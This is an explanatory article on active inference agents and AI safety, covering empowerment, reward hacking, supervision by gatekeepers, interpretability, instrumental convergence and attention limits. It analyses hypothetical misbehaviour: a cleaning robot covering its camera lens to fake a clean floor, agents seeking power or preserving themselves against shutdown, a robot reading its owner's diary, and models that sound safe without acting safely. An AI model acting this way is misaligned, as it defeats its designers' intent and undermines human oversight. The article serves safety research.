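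A fixed concern for others made the agents easy to exploit. Against a partner that always defected, the agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating and earned nothing, although it predicted the defections almost perfectly. It cooperated because cooperating scored 0.6 × 5 = 3, while defecting scored only 1. Albarracin and colleagues say the results are not specific to active inference, and their agents chose actions using the game's payoffs directly.

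### Empowerment as a measure of agency

In the paper *Active Inference* (2026), Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues propose a way to measure how much agency a system has. They require an agent's actions to be intentional (coming from its beliefs and desires) and rational (following from its model of the world). An observer should also be able to explain the actions by tracing them to the agent's internal states. They measure agency by empowerment, the largest possible mutual information between an agent's action and its next observation. Empowerment is high when different actions reliably lead to different results.

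They calculate empowerment for a T-maze with a perfect cue, where one arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock. At the start, each arm is equally likely to hold either, so going left and going right have the same predicted outcomes. The agent therefore has only two distinguishable options, an arm or the cue, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Entering an arm traps the agent and reduces its empowerment to zero, but visiting the cue first lets it tell all three actions apart, which raises its empowerment to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

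Poor sensing leaves an agent with less control. In the hand-worked maze, where the arms are unreliable, a perfect cue would raise empowerment from 1 bit to 1.29 bits, but a cue with κ = 0.75 would raise it only to 1.06 bits.

Wilson and colleagues suggest matching governance to an agent's empowerment. Under their proposal, an agent with no empowerment responds only to physical constraints, one with an intermediate amount also responds to external controls and changes to its preferences, and one with the maximum needs norms or other influences that work through its own model. They present the T-maze as a demonstration, but they don't test any controls in it. The three levels of empowerment also belong to one agent at different points in the maze, so a single move would change the kind of governance it needs, even though a physical constraint such as a locked door would stop it at all three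 levels.

The measure also depends on how the designer encodes observations. Wilson and colleagues note that a standard software version of the maze has 24 distinct observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start.

### Reward hacking with a preference distribution

An agent hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the reward function to score well without doing what its designer wanted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that the many known examples have typically been benign. Wen presents reward hacking as a danger of reinforcement learning and contrasts it with an active inference agent's drive to keep a stable, predictable model of the world.

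A preference distribution can have the same flaw. Suppose a cleaning robot has a preference of 0.99 for its camera to show no dirt and 0.01 for it to show some. The camera shows no dirt 90 per cent of the time if the robot cleans, and all of the time if it covers the lens. Covering the lens has a lower expected free energy (0.01) than cleaning (0.14), so the robot covers the lens. These scores already include the value of gaining information about the floor.

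As with the film of steam in the first section, the robot would be harder to fool if its preference were about the hidden state, here the floor. But a reinforcement learner that plans over beliefs could also be rewarded for a clean floor. Either robot might knock over a vase if nobody had thought to include it in the preference or reward. If the universality claim in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* is correct, it also covers reinforcement learners that hack their rewards.

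In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) hide the true preference distribution from the agent as an extra precaution against reward hacking. A separate gatekeeper uses this distribution to evaluate the agent's plans and intervenes when the risk is too high. In their driving simulation, up to 12 of the 24 cars had gatekeepers, which simulated possible futures and switched the cars between aggressive and defensive driving. When all 12 had gatekeepers, there were fewer crashes than when those cars always drove aggressively. The 12 cars also had a better overall score, which combined crashes, speed and distance from other cars, than when they always drove aggressively or always drove defensively.

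This is measured evidence that outside supervision can help, but it doesn't test active inference. The gatekeepers could observe everything relevant, so Walters and colleagues dropped the information terms from the risk score, leaving a score based only on ordinary expected utility.

### Reading a model that has grown

The proposals differ on whether people can read an active inference agent's model. Wilson and colleagues say that an observer can inspect the agent's beliefs, preferences and predictions and reconstruct why it acted. Wen says that in complex environments the model's numerical tables are no more transparent than a neural network's weights.

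Both can be right, because readability depends on size. The table for a T-maze fits on a page. A world with ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 states, so the transition table for one action has over a million entries. Each entry has a clear meaning, but nobody could read them all. Even the foraging agents on a six-by-six grid were hard to explain. Grimbly and colleagues could inspect every probability but could only suggest why the uniform agent got worse when its signals improved.

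Sentences are easier to read, but they may not describe what drives an agent's behaviour. Wen acknowledges this problem and warns that other language models may learn to give responses that sound safe without acting safely. In the workspace experiments at Anthropic, an altered model identified a Spanish passage as French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. To test whether an agent's stated beliefs drive its behaviour, researchers could edit one of them and check whether the agent's actions changed to match.

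### Curiosity and the pursuit of power

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Leventov, who answered Byrnes's objections, argues that active inference formalises this tendency. Whatever an agent prefers, it can lower its expected free energy over a long future by planning further ahead and getting better at carrying out its plans. He also worries that a capable AI might regard itself as a minimiser of free energy and prioritise minimising it over the safety preferences its designers gave it. He raises the idea of an AI that can perceive the world only through conversations with people.

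The argument is plausible for an agent whose preferences are hard to satisfy in a changing world, but it doesn't cover every agent. One that strongly preferred to be switched off might score best by switching itself off. The value of information gain, however, doesn't depend on the agent's preferences, so agents with otherwise different goals share it as an aim.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that curiosity can lead to power-seeking even when power brings no immediate reward. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and would be impossible to run, and a version of it that learns. They say that if two regions offer the same short-term reward, an agent that seeks empowerment will prefer the one with more options. They treat reducing uncertainty and keeping control as closely connected, and their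 argument is entirely theoretical.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) quotes a claim that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all plans are equally risky. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) distinguishes the two ideas more clearly, associating empowerment with control over the environment and expected free energy with gaining information.

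Curiosity and empowerment can conflict. When the cue had κ = 0.75, the one-move rat entered an arm because it expected to learn more there. If the arm were a trap, the rat would lose all its empowerment by entering. Curiosity and empowerment agree in the maze of Wilson and colleagues because the designers modelled the arms as places where the rat has nothing to learn.

Curiosity can be dangerous even in an agent that doesn't seek power. For example, it led AXIOM to seek out collisions in the road-crossing game. A robot that was trying to find out how its owner was feeling might read their diary if this was more informative than asking. Walters and colleagues suggest that safety-critical systems could use the free energy of the future, which penalises information gain. But this would also discourage clarifying questions, which Da Costa and colleagues count among the safety benefits of active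 inference.

Active inference doesn't seem to remove instrumental convergence, and some of its advocates expect agents to show it. Wen predicts that agents will manage resources strategically, preserve themselves and build reputations. He hopes to control these behaviours by making agents state such aims in plain language. The robot that follows Asimov's laws learns to protect itself because this serves its main goal. Nobody has built these systems, so these claims remain predictions.

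### What an agent overlooks when information is scarce

An agent can't adjust its actions to protect something it has no information about. Suppose a cleaning robot allocates information as the driver did, with stakes of 16 for the dirt, 4 for the furniture and 1 for the cat, but its owner would have put the cat at 16. With three bits to allocate, the robot gives the cat none, so it takes the same route wherever the cat is. The total loss by the owner's stakes is 18. Allocating the three bits according to those stakes would have reduced it to about 7.6.

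With six bits, the robot gives one to the cat, and the loss falls to 4.5 even though the stakes are still wrong. A mistake in the preferences therefore does more harm when information is scarce. If the designers had left the cat out, the robot would give it no bits at any capacity. The First Law agent has a similar problem, because it values other people and animals only as far as they affect its targets.

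Wilson and colleagues suggest that agents could seek information only about things they have preferences over, but they have not tested the idea. This restriction might make a robot less intrusive, but it would also make it less likely to discover harm that nobody had anticipated. Agents in Wen's design give priority to reports with high free energy, so they might also overlook damage that happens every day and surprises nobody.

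The calculation for the cat is only an argument, but *Governance Decay* measured a related kind of neglect in language-model agents. Those agents lost the rule itself because their context was limited, whereas the robot still has a preference about the cat but lacks the information to act on it.

A designer can sometimes address a concern without giving the agent more information. If the robot always moves slowly, the cat has time to escape, and the robot doesn't need to know where the cat is. An agent can follow a rule that applies everywhere even under a tight limit on attention, because the rule requires no information about the situation.

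This also explains how a limit can make behaviour easier to predict. Suppose a robot enters the nursery by default in one situation out of 1,000, and its choices can depart from that default by at most 0.1 nats on average. It can then enter the nursery at most about 3.7 per cent of the time, whatever its goal. With a limit of 1 nat, the maximum would be about 22 per cent. Such a guarantee would be useful for an agent whose preferences nobody fully trusts, provided that the default was safe and the limit held.

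The evidence from simulations is mixed. Arumugam and colleagues' slot-machine player used fewer machines as the penalty on information rose, which made its choices easier to predict. But Fox and Tishby's robot acted largely at random when the penalty was high. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), simulated agents explored broadly when they had plenty of energy and concentrated on fewer actions when they were running low. Active inference agents showed the same general pattern, but they were short of energy rather than information.

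Even when a limit makes an agent predictable, people may not like its behaviour. If a robot ignores the cat on every trip, its owner can at least predict this and keep the cat in another room.
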